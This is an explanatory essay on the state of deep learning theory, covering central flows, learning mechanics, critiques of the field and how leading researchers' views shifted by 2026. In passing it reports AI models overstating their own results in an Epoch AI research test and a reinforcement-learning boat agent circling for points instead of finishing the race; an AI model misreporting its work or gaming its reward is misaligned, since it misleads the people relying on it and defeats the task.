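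Take the case in which the network bounces along a single direction u, the one with the sharpest curvature S. Let w be its average position and x its current distance from w along u. The gradient at the network's actual position is then approximately

∇L(w) + xSu + ½x²∇S(w)

The first term is the ordinary slope of the loss, and the second throws the network back across the valley. The third arises because the curvature differs from place to place. A step against it moves the network towards flatter ground. Over many steps x is positive about as often as negative, so the second term averages out, but x² is never negative, so the third does not. If σ² is the average of x², the average position moves according to

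dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

It remains to find σ². Since experiments show that the curvature stays near 2/η, the team chose the one value that keeps it exactly there:

σ² = 2⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ / ‖∇S‖²

Suppose that −∇L is (3, 1) and ∇S is (2, 0), so only movement in the first coordinate changes the curvature. Then σ² = 2 × 6/4 = 3, and the correction is −½ × 3 × (2, 0) = (−3, 0). The correction cancels the movement that would have raised the curvature and leaves movement along (0, 1), which still lowers the loss.

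The equation also explains why the loss can jump up and down while training makes progress. The average loss is the loss at the average position plus σ²/η, which comes from the bouncing. The team proved that the loss at the average position never rises along the flow.

They tested the theory on six kinds of network, three trained to recognize small images and three to sort sequences. They compared the central flow with real training started from the same weights. In a vision transformer with a learning rate of 0.01, the curvature reached the threshold of 200 after about 2,900 steps. The usual smooth approximation to gradient descent then drifted steadily away from the real weights, while the central flow stayed close. Later the weights bounced in three directions at once. The bounces looked erratic, but the flow correctly predicted their average squared size in each direction.

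The fit got worse with high learning rates, large spikes and activation functions that have a kink. It was also often worse with cross-entropy, the loss that language models use. The theory covered only training that uses the whole dataset at every step and has no momentum (a running average of past gradients), whereas developers of language models train on small batches and mostly use momentum. Nobody can use a central flow to avoid a training run, because calculating it requires the real network and takes more computation than training it.

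Its value is explanatory. The team also derived a flow for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, and then removed the term that pushes it towards flatter regions. Without that term, the flow moved into sharper regions, took smaller steps and lowered the loss more slowly. The bouncing therefore helps RMSProp learn faster, which is hard to guess from its update rule.

Others have since refined the idea. *Edge Flow* (2026) found that the central flow matched the training of a convolutional network well, but held the curvature exactly at the threshold, while the real curvature first overshot it and then settled. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, November 2026) extended central flows to momentum and to Adam. It also showed that the central flow differs from a rival model of the bouncing because the rival averages over only the fastest swings, while the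 central flow averages over slower ones too. Describing training on small batches is still an open problem.

### Learning mechanics

Cohen is one of fourteen researchers who wrote *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, which appeared in April 2026. Most of them had just finished their doctorates. Two of them told Imbue, an AI company that supported the work, that the paper came out of a week together in a cabin in the Berkshires. The points they wrote on whiteboards there were first meant as advice to newcomers, and they later decided that each was also evidence that a theory was emerging.

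| Line of evidence | Example in deep learning | Counterpart in physics |
|---|---|---|
| Models that theorists can solve exactly | Networks without nonlinear functions | The hydrogen atom |
| Limits that simplify the mathematics | Infinitely wide networks | A gas with infinitely many particles |
| Simple empirical laws | Scaling laws, curvature that hovers at 2/η | The laws of Kepler, Hooke and Ohm |
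| Hyperparameters with separable effects | muP, the rule for wider networks | The number that indicates whether a fluid will flow smoothly |
| Behaviour common to many systems | Image generators of different designs that make nearly the same picture from the same noise | Magnets and liquids that behave alike near a critical point |

The first row is easy to illustrate. Take a network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, and suppose that it should learn to multiply by s. If both weights start out equal, their product a grows during training as

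da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Growth is slow while a is small, then fast, then slow again as a approaches s. If a starts at 0.001, it reaches half its final value at time 1.04 when s is 4, and at 3.45 when s is 1. Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that, under certain conditions, a larger network of this kind learns each pattern in its data separately in this way. It therefore learns strong patterns before weak ones, each in a fairly sudden jump. Networks with nonlinear functions often learn simple patterns first as well.

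Some rows support the title better than others. The first two contain theory, but about simplified networks. Scaling laws are measurements. So is the finding that language models represent things more like vision models do as they improve, though how strong that similarity looks depends on how researchers measure it. Such regularities give reason for hope because they suggest that there is something simple to explain, but they are not themselves explanations.

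Learning mechanics, the theory that Simon and colleagues expect, would describe how a network's parameters change during training. They want it to reduce the need for tuning, help developers design datasets and give safety research a firmer foundation. They also want to make explicit where it fails, and they propose at least one idea that experiments could refute. According to their "Discretization Hypothesis", a finite network approximates an infinite one, much as a weather model approximates the air by dividing it into a grid. A smaller network should then cost less but generally perform worse. Finding a general benefit of finite size that nothing else could provide would refute the hypothesis.

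Simon and colleagues expect several objections. One is that decades of work have produced no theory. They reply that large networks are recent, that far more people now study them, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. Others doubt that anyone could derive the behaviour of a large language model from first principles. They agree that this will take a long time, but say that partial theories, such as the one behind muP, are useful in the meantime. Some critics say that only a model's high-level behaviour matters. They answer that researchers will need a psychology of models as well as a physics and a biology.

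### Too modest an aim?

Chan's *Quick Paper Review* found the case that some theory will exist stronger than the case that it will be useful or broad. Chan wrote that theorists had so far used learning mechanics mainly to explain known facts. Chan also objected that learning mechanics does not try to uncover the algorithm a particular network has learned, so nobody could use it to audit a model. In a comment under *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, Chan said that academics had lowered their ambition so far "as to be uninteresting".

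A reader compared today's theorists to physicists of the early twentieth century trying to understand the sun. The reader argued that each of the physicists' tools explained only a little until there were enough of them to work together. Chan answered that physicists before the Second World War already knew what the sun consists of and where its energy comes from. Deep learning has scaling laws, which resemble the physicists' statistical relationships, but only a rudimentary account of how training produces a capable system. Chan favoured much more research on theory, but wanted any new approach to start from a clear insight that the old one lacked.

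Within days, Chan partly retracted the review. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* gives more credit to the work on infinitely wide networks that led to muP. Chan used to shrug when mathematically gifted newcomers asked what to study, but now recommends this work first. Chan did not withdraw the rest of the criticism. A theory that explains why large networks generalize, which features they learn and why some architectures work is still "far from established".

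The complaint about known facts is a little unfair to the best of this work. The central flow gave the size of bounces that had seemed unpredictable, and Cagnetta and colleagues calculated the exponent of a scaling law largely from the statistics of text. Chan is right about auditing, because learning mechanics describes averages over many weights and examples. Whether theorists became less ambitious depends on the comparison. They gave up guarantees for every case, most of which had been too weak to use, and gained numbers that match experiments. They are aiming lower than researchers who hope to reverse-engineer a whole model.

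### A theory of data

Another reader of Chan's review suggested that if sophisticated theories of learning explain so little about leading models, most of the complexity must come from the data. Writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but nobody knows a principled way to work this out from the three tasks' loss functions alone. Without one, it is hard to explain why practice at one task helps with another.

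Chan was not persuaded, and asked why a theory of data would be useful if theories of learning have not been. The random-label experiment had already shown in 2016 that a theory of generalization must take account of what the network is supposed to learn. But data alone cannot explain learning, because a rock learns nothing from any amount of it. Simon and colleagues think theories of both learning and data are necessary, and list a theory of natural data among their ten open problems.

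There is not much of one yet. The sympathetic researcher who wrote *thoughts on learning mechanics* had never come across a satisfying theory of data. The nearest thing, in this researcher's view, is work on single-index models, in which the answer depends on only one direction in the input:

y = g(w · x)

The input x may have thousands of coordinates, but only its component along w affects the answer, and the learner has to find w. The difficulty of finding w depends on g. Suppose that the inputs are random and equally likely to point in any direction. If g(z) = z, a learner can multiply each input by its answer and take the average, which points along w. If g(z) = z², then x and −x have the same answer, so the average is zero and the learner needs a subtler method. This result shows how data affect learning, but in a setting far simpler than learning about Ruby and jet turbines.

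### Four other programmes

Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, starts from the fact that many settings of a network's weights can produce the same function. Suppose a network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and the right output is always zero. The network is correct if either weight is zero. If both weights lie between −1 and 1 and the loss is (w₁w₂)², about 5.6 per cent of all settings have a loss below 0.0001. If the loss were w₁² + w₂², so that both weights had to be near zero, only 0.008 per cent would. A Bayesian learner, which takes all possible settings into account, therefore favours functions that many settings produce, and these tend to be simple. Chan credits the theory with real insights. But one of its defenders acknowledged in a comment on Chan's second post that it shows only that very large models need not generalize badly, not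 why they generalize well, and that gradient descent is not a Bayesian learner.

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li proved theorems about the convergence of very wide networks and then turned to controlled experiments, in a series called *Physics of Language Models*. They trained small language models on biographies of invented people, so they knew exactly which facts each model had read and how often. In 2024 they reported that a well-trained model can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter if it reads each fact about a thousand times. Nobody could have measured that number on ordinary web text. Developers can use it even though nobody has derived it from theory.

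Sanjeev Arora, who had also worked on generalization bounds, and Anirudh Goyal proposed a theory of skills in 2023. They assume that each piece of text requires a random combination of skills and that a model's avoidable loss reflects the pieces it fails to understand. With ten times the parameters and data, that loss falls by about half. The theory then predicts that the larger model handles combinations of, say, four skills as well as the smaller one handled pairs. A thousand skills have about eight trillion combinations of five, too many for a model to have trained on them all. The theory therefore offers an explanation of how models could succeed at combinations that were not in their training data, but it assumes the scaling law and does not specify what a skill is.

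Other theorists returned to the old question of what a network can represent, where they still prove theorems in the classical style. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that a transformer that must answer immediately can solve only a limited class of problems. Under a standard assumption, that class excludes tracking five objects through an arbitrarily long series of rearrangements. If the transformer can first write out a number of intermediate steps that grows polynomially with the length of the problem, it can in principle solve every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. This helps explain why chains of thought are useful, but it does not show that training will find the right steps.

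### Which puzzles are worth solving?

Experiments also produce more surprising results than anyone can explain. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Alan Jeffares and Mihaela van der Schaar of the University of Cambridge argue that theorists have spent too much effort on curiosities. The papers that introduced three of these curiosities, including double descent, had over 7,000 citations in total by June 2025.

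Another is grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and learns to handle new ones only much later. Researchers have seen it mainly on small, artificial tasks such as arithmetic, and attempts to find it in realistic settings have failed. The third is the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large untrained network contains a much smaller one that would do just as well if developers trained it alone. The evidence for it is good, but the usual way to find the small network is to train the large one first, so developers don't avoid that training. Jonathan Frankle, who proposed the hypothesis, said in 2023 that he no longer thought people should work on it.

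Jeffares and van der Schaar still want theorists to study such effects, but to use them to test broad theories of learning instead of inventing a separate explanation for each. Work on grokking, for example, exposed a numerical instability in softmax and led to a more stable version. They also recommend habits from the natural sciences, such as registering predictions in advance. This is close to what Rahimi and Recht asked for in 2017. But it is hard to know beforehand which curiosities will matter. The hovering curvature might have looked like a mere curiosity in 2021, and it became the basis of the central flow.

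### Theorists in industry

Some theorists went to work at companies. Greg Yang, who derived muP, helped found xAI in 2023, and Allen-Zhu did much of his work on language models at Meta. Jamie Simon, a research fellow at Imbue, said in the Imbue interview that the large companies have "massive science of scaling teams", which measure how each hyperparameter should change with the others. Simon regards this as an early form of theory, because once the teams find that some exponent is about two, a theorist can often work out why.

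Such teams suggest that companies value careful measurement, but not necessarily that they want derivations. In Under the Assumptions' *The point of deep learning theory (and this blog)*, a theorist reports that people keep asking whether OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI care about theory, and admits to not knowing.

### Will AI supply the theory first?

Simon and colleagues also consider the objection that AI will understand itself before people understand it. They reply that theory is already useful, that human experts will probably stay involved in major discoveries for some time, and that people need a theory they can read to oversee AI. Chan thought this was the weakest of their replies, mostly because Chan doubts that current theory is useful.

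The second part now looks less plausible for mathematics. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that in September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard some problems are for computers. Anthropic writes in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that its model found the core algorithm with no human input.

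Those problems had precise statements, and a computer could check the answers. Much of deep learning theory is not yet in that form. One open problem Simon and colleagues list is how to define the features a network learns, and a proof checker can't determine whether a definition is good. An AI system could help with that too, but it would have to propose definitions, run experiments and judge the results honestly.

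Recent evidence on such work is mixed. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results, the sort of poor empiricism Rahimi and Recht had complained about. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method. This was a single task, and it tested whether models could invent a method, not whether they could explain one.

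METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. If AI speeds up building models more than studying them, people's understanding of them will fall further behind, at least for a while.

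### A proof that nobody understands

If an AI system proved an important theorem about deep learning, the proof might be correct but too long or strange for anyone to follow. Theoretical computer scientists already have a milder version of this problem. *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, by the programme committee of one of their leading conferences, says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference now requires a video in which an author explains the work.

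An unreadable proof might be enough to provide a guarantee. If a theorem established that a diagnostic network errs on at most 1 per cent of patients who meet certain conditions, a hospital could rely on it without reading the proof. Its staff would only have to understand the conditions and check that their patients meet them. That would partly address Rahimi's worry about machine learning in healthcare.

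A proof that nobody can follow would not give Rahimi and Recht what they asked for in their addendum, experiments that show engineers what causes what. An engineer whose training run fails needs to know which assumption broke and what to change, and such a proof is little help with that. The derivation of the central flow is much less rigorous than a checked proof, but a reader can see from it why the curvature stops rising and where the argument might go wrong. Unreadable proofs may become readable with time, however. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs of that result within days.

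## How did leading researchers' positions change between 2017 and 2026?

Many of the statements that people quote in this debate address only whether developers can reach human-level AI just by scaling up today's methods, which is a separate question from whether anyone needs a theory of deep learning. Dario Amodei co-wrote OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws and runs a company that trains some of the largest models, yet in 2025 he called it urgent to understand these models. Someone else may think that language models are a dead end and want a better architecture, without caring much about theory.

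### Sutskever and the age of research

Ilya Sutskever believed in scale early, and said in a 2014 talk that a very big network with a large dataset was guaranteed to succeed. He was also open about how little he understood the results. In May 2023, as OpenAI's chief scientist, he said that his team had not built ChatGPT, only a process that builds it. He said the result was "so mysterious, and you can study it for years", according to VentureBeat's *Even OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever calls deep learning alchemy*.

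Three months later, Sutskever gave theorists in Berkeley his own argument for why pretraining works. Suppose a program compresses two collections of data together. A good program saves space by using whatever the two have in common, so the joint file is smaller than two separate files combined. A model that predicts text well is a good compressor of text, so it should pick up structure that helps with other tasks too. Sutskever was therefore interested in theory even during the years he later called the age of scaling.

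His tone changed in late 2024. He told Reuters that the 2010s had been the age of scaling, and then told the NeurIPS conference that pretraining as people knew it would end, because there is only one internet to train on. His best-known statement came on 25 November 2025, in the Dwarkesh Patel interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research, that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling, and that the field was now returning to research, "just with big computers". A year earlier he had placed the 2010s in the age of scaling, so his dates are not a reliable history of the field.

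His reasons were that the supply of text is finite, that companies had liked pretraining because it was a low-risk way to spend money, and that reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute per attempt and teaches the model relatively little. He also doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. On the corrected Chinchilla formula, a hundred times the compute cuts the avoidable loss by slightly more than half, but no one can tell from the formula whether that would be transformative.

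Sutskever's main reason was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, while the other does very well after 100 hours and will probably have the better career. Models resemble the first student. They pass hard tests, but when they fix a bug they introduce a second one, and when they fix that they bring back the first. A teenager, by contrast, learns to drive in about ten hours. Evolution may explain that, since our ancestors needed good eyesight and movement. But our ancestors did no mathematics or programming, and people learn those efficiently too, so Sutskever concluded that people may have a better learning algorithm.

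A tighter generalization bound would not meet this complaint, because Sutskever meant learning from few examples and carrying a skill over to different tasks.

He also did not ask for theorems. He recalled the earlier age of research as a time when people tried things until something interesting happened. He pointed out that AlexNet, the image network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, needed only two graphics chips, and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. He expects value functions to be useful. A value function estimates how well an attempt is going while it is still under way, much as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. A model could then learn that an approach was bad without waiting for the final grade. Asked about research taste, he spoke of beauty, simplicity and inspiration from the brain, and of the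 conviction that keeps a researcher going when a bug spoils the experiment.

The interview contains one hint of theory. Sutskever believes that some principle explains why people learn so well, and said that the ideas his company, Safe Superintelligence, is testing concern "understanding generalization". He would not describe them, so outsiders can't tell whether he has a theory or a promising trick. He also has a financial interest in the claim that ideas now matter more than size, because the company had raised $3 billion, much less than its largest rivals.

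Three days after the interview, Sutskever softened his position. He wrote that scaling would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that something important would still be missing, as The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports.

### LeCun and Sutton against language models

Yann LeCun has hardly moved on either question, though he is sometimes described as a convert from optimism to doubt. In 2019, little more than a year after he rejected the charge of alchemy, he wrote that research "would greatly benefit from better theoretical understanding" in a workshop abstract, which appears in the agenda in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Deep Learning*. In 2023, according to VentureBeat, he was still complaining about people who "readily dismiss bona fide engineering and empirical science as alchemy".

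LeCun's doubts about scaling date from 2020, the year GPT-3 was released. That October, he compared building intelligent machines by scaling up language models to building high-altitude aeroplanes to reach the moon. He gave his current reasons in a conversation with James Manyika in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). In his view, a language model can give a probability to every possible next token because the list is finite, but nobody can do the same for every possible next frame of a video. A pure language model also doesn't predict what its actions would do to the world, so it can't plan by comparing possible outcomes. And experts can't write example answers for every question users might ask, so the model sometimes fails badly on an unfamiliar one.

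LeCun's alternative is a kind of model called JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns the input into an abstract summary, and another predicts the next summary instead of the next pixels. Developers have to stop the encoder from giving every input the same summary, which would make prediction trivial. LeCun compares predicting summaries to using the ideal gas law, which leaves out individual molecules. He expects JEPA models to do part of what theory does in other sciences, by making accurate predictions that they can't necessarily explain. Such prediction without explanation is close to what he defended in 2017.

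Many people used Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* to justify scaling language models, so his later criticism of these models looks like a change of sides. In September 2025 he told Patel, in *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, that they learn what a person would say, not what will happen. He argued that they have no goal involving the outside world, so in ordinary use they get no feedback on whether they said the right thing. Patel objected that a model trained to solve mathematics problems does have a goal. Sutton accepted that for mathematics, where a program can work out the consequences of its assumptions, but said that the consequences of actions in the physical world "have to be learned" by acting.

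Patel also asked why developers couldn't start from a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton saw no reason in principle why they couldn't. But he said that in every earlier case he knew of, researchers who started from human knowledge became attached to it, and people with more scalable methods overtook them. He regards language models as a mixed case, since they use massive computation but also a huge amount of human knowledge. He is applying his old lesson to a new example, so it is hard to call this a change of mind.

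Sutton is also hopeful that researchers will understand the principles of intelligence. He told the Heidelberg Laureate Forum in 2025 that they would do so within his young listeners' lifetimes, according to Skuse's *When the Stochastic Parrot Spoke for Itself… and Flew Away*. This is compatible with his 2019 remark that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex, because a short learning rule can produce a mind that nobody can summarise.

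### Hinton's turn

Geoffrey Hinton's position changed more than either of theirs. In September 2017 he told Axios that he was deeply suspicious of backpropagation, the standard way to calculate gradients, and that researchers should throw it away and start again. In February 2020 he asked on Twitter whether people would want to ban an AI surgeon that could not explain itself but cured 90 per cent of patients, compared with 80 per cent for a human surgeon. He evidently thought that a good record could make up for a lack of understanding.

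In May 2023 Hinton left Google and told The New York Times that he no longer thought AI was 30 to 50 years or more from overtaking people. He had come to suspect that AI systems learn better than the brain in some ways. He also said that companies should not scale up AI further until they understood whether they could control it. He had become more confident in current methods but less comfortable with not understanding them. The surgeon example doesn't cover this worry, because a patient can look up the surgeon's record, and no such record exists for a system more capable than people.

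### What became of the accusers

In 2017 Ali Rahimi said he wanted to live in a society whose systems rested on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge" (Synced, 2017). He and colleagues published practical suggestions the following year, but he otherwise seems to have taken little public part in the debate.

Ben Recht later ran the kind of experiment that the two had asked for. By 2019 researchers had been tuning models against the same test images for years, which by textbook standards should have made the scores meaningless. Recht and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models that had been best on the old images were generally still best on the new ones, so common practice was sounder than the theory had suggested.

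Recht has since become more doubtful about theory. A 2025 reading list from HLRS describes his post *Reshelving generalization* as pessimistic about generalization theory. Mark Schmidt of the University of British Columbia, in a slide for his 2026 ICML tutorial *Is numerical optimization theory irrelevant to machine learning practice in 2026?*, quotes him as "skeptical that optimization theory helps us do anything". But Recht also criticizes current practice. In a 2026 blog post, he wrote of today's AI products, "We make them better by blindly optimizing without understanding." These views are consistent with his 2017 call for better experiments instead of more theorems.

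### Theorists who changed their question

Sanjeev Arora worked on compression bounds in 2018, and in 2019 he convened a panel at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton on whether deep learning was alchemy or science. He proposed his theory of skills in 2023. In an October 2025 talk, *LLM Skills and Metacognition* (Arora, 2025), he argued that language models also develop the ability to think about their own thinking, and he proposed measuring this ability and using it to improve training. Arora still wants explanations, but more of what models can do than of why their test error is low.

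In 2019, Zico Kolter helped show that a whole class of bounds might never explain generalization. In December 2024, he gave a talk titled *Is this really science? A lukewarm defense of alchemy* at a NeurIPS workshop on scientific methods for understanding neural networks (Kolter, 2024). The title is weak evidence that his position had changed sharply, and his research suggests a smaller shift. He co-wrote the 2021 paper whose experiments found curvature hovering at the edge of stability, as well as the central-flow paper that explained much of this behavior. He started with careful measurement and then helped build a theory to fit it. He had joined OpenAI's board four months before the talk, but the timing doesn't show that this influenced him.

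Sébastien Bubeck became known for theorems about optimization. In 2021 he and Mark Sellke proved, for a broad class of data, that a model can fit n noisy examples of d dimensions each with about n parameters, but needs about n × d to fit them smoothly. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, which have 3,072 numbers each, that would be about 154 million parameters. The result gave a theoretical reason to make networks large. In 2023 he led *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a collection of informal experiments on GPT-4, and in 2024 he moved from Microsoft to OpenAI. Yet *Sparks* ended by calling it urgent to find out how such systems work.

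In 2018 the theorist Boaz Barak defended searching under the street light. In *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* he agreed with LeCun up to a point, but compared machine learning to cryptography before Claude Shannon and the inventors of public-key encryption, a period he calls alchemy when he teaches it. The comparison is hopeful, since cryptography did acquire a theory. He was still working on guarantees in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?* (Bansal, Kaplun and Barak, 2020). The paper started from the random-label experiment and bounded the error of systems that first learn features without labels and then fit a simple classifier to them. Memorizing random labels is much harder for such systems, so the bound could be useful.

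Barak joined OpenAI in 2024 and works on safety. In a list of thoughts on the subject published in January 2025, he wrote that interpretability is neither sufficient nor necessary for alignment. He disagrees with Amodei on this, although both work for companies that scale language models.

| Person | Early position | Later position | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever | Scale guarantees success (2014) | Scaling helps, but something is missing (2025) | Evidence about data and generalization; employer |
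| LeCun | Engineering can precede theory (2017); language models will not reach human-level AI (2020) | The same on both (2026) | Employer |
| Sutton | General methods with more compute win (2019) | Learning from experience will beat language models (2025) | The case to which he applied the principle |
| Hinton | Replace backpropagation (2017); accept a black box that works (2020) | Do not scale further without knowing how to keep control (2023) | Evidence from language models; employer |
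| Recht | Better experiments (2017) | Sceptical of theory and of blind optimization (2026) | Mostly emphasis |
| Arora | Why do large networks generalize? (2018) | How do models combine skills? (2023 to 2025) | Question |
| Kolter | Many bounds cannot explain generalization (2019) | Lukewarm defence of alchemy (2024) | Method: more measurement |
| Bubeck | Theorems on optimization and robustness (to 2021) | Experiments on GPT-4 (2023) | Evidence, question and employer |
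| Barak | Start with simple cases (2018) | Alignment does not require interpretability (2025) | Question and employer |

### How the forecasts turned out

LeCun made one forecast specific enough to test, and it failed. In January 2022 he said on a podcast that no model trained on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would ever learn that pushing a table also moves an object on it, because nobody writes this down. Chatbots trained on text were soon answering correctly when asked what happens to the object. This is evidence against his claim about what text contains, but weaker evidence against his claim that such models plan poorly.

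Arora's timetable, by contrast, now looks too slow. In September 2025, according to Skuse, he thought that a superhuman AI mathematician was likely, perhaps within five to ten years. His definition is demanding, because the system would have to prove everything that people have proved and more. But within about a year, AI systems had solved the Navier–Stokes problem and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

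The same results count against the expectation that language models would stall by 2026, as does Epoch AI's index, which was above its earlier trend in November 2026. In his interview with Patel, Sutskever discussed what it would look like if the current approach "stalls out", but three days later he issued a correction ruling out a stall. So far, the evidence fits the correction better than the interview.

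None of this shows that scale alone was enough, because between 2025 and 2026 developers also improved their algorithms, trained models on more kinds of tasks and had large teams of agents work together. Nobody has published a test in which a company keeps its 2025 methods and changes only the amount of compute. Sutskever had foreseen the difficulty when he said it becomes ambiguous whether a new way of training is "scaling" or just a better use of resources.

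LeCun and Sutton can also accept the mathematical results without changing their positions. Sutton had already treated mathematics as a separate case. LeCun says that a system that generates many candidate answers and selects the best is no longer a pure language model, and the agents that solved Navier–Stokes presumably worked more like that. But if every success requires an addition to the language model, his claim about pure language models becomes hard to refute and rather uninteresting, since few developers still rely on pure language models for hard problems.

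Sutskever's claim about learning efficiency has held up better, mainly because the new results hardly test it. Proving a famous theorem does not show that a model learned from few examples. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) contrasts Waymo's cars, which have covered more than 200 million miles and still make odd mistakes, with the article's author, who learned to drive in about 50 hours. Waymo's system is not a language model, so the comparison supports a point about machine learning in general.

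The alternatives have produced few results so far. LeCun's company AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion, and David Silver, a former student of Sutton's, has raised a similar amount for a company that will rely on reinforcement learning without human examples. According to Transformer, Silver's company has no product yet, and LeCun's had no plans to generate revenue when it raised its money. The chief executive of another start-up compares today's models of the physical world to GPT-2 and hopes to improve them with much more data, so these companies are moving away from text prediction more than from scale. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, estimated that there is about a 50 per cent chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

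If Silver's approach works, understanding may become more urgent. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, told Transformer that language models are probably easier to align because they absorb roughly normal human values from text. A system that learned only from its own rewards would not have that advantage. OpenAI once trained such an agent to race boats, and it circled endlessly to collect points instead of finishing the course.

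### Are famous researchers typical?

Journalists mostly interview people who win prizes or found companies, and researchers who change their minds get more attention than those who don't. Founders also need investors, so Sutskever, LeCun and Silver benefit if people believe that scaling is not enough, just as Amodei benefits if they believe that it still works. A field can also change as younger researchers join it, even if nobody changes their mind. The machine ethicist Thomas Krendl Gilbert told VentureBeat in 2023 that LeCun's generation had fought to have its methods accepted as science, while many younger researchers at AI companies did not care whether anyone called their work scientific.

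In surveys, however, most respondents did not expect scaling to be enough. In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues asked 480 language researchers whether scaling up existing techniques would solve practically any important problem in their field. Only 17 per cent agreed, but respondents had guessed that 47 per cent would, apparently because the optimists were so prominent. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people, 76 per cent of whom thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling current approaches would produce human-level general intelligence. Respondents chose to take part, and they answered before the results of 2026.

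There is less evidence about researchers' views on theory, and no large survey seems to have included a question about whether progress or safety requires a theory of deep learning. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and only 20 per cent thought it more likely than not that users would be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices by 2028. This forecast doesn't show how many of them thought developers needed that understanding.

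Schmidt's tutorial is the nearest substitute, though he chose whom to quote. In 2015 he thought the theory and practice of optimization were coming together, but he says the gap between them has since become enormous. The optimizer Adam began as a course project. AdamW is now a standard version of Adam, but reviewers rejected the paper on it three times, partly because it lacked theoretical justification. Even so, Schmidt argues theory helps practitioners understand step sizes and batch sizes. Among the researchers he quotes, James Martens considers optimization theory "still a bit relevant", and Martin Jaggi is pleasantly surprised that classical questions are back at the centre of attention. Jason Lee, who worked with Kolter on the central flow, advises people to understand existing optimizers before inventing new ones.
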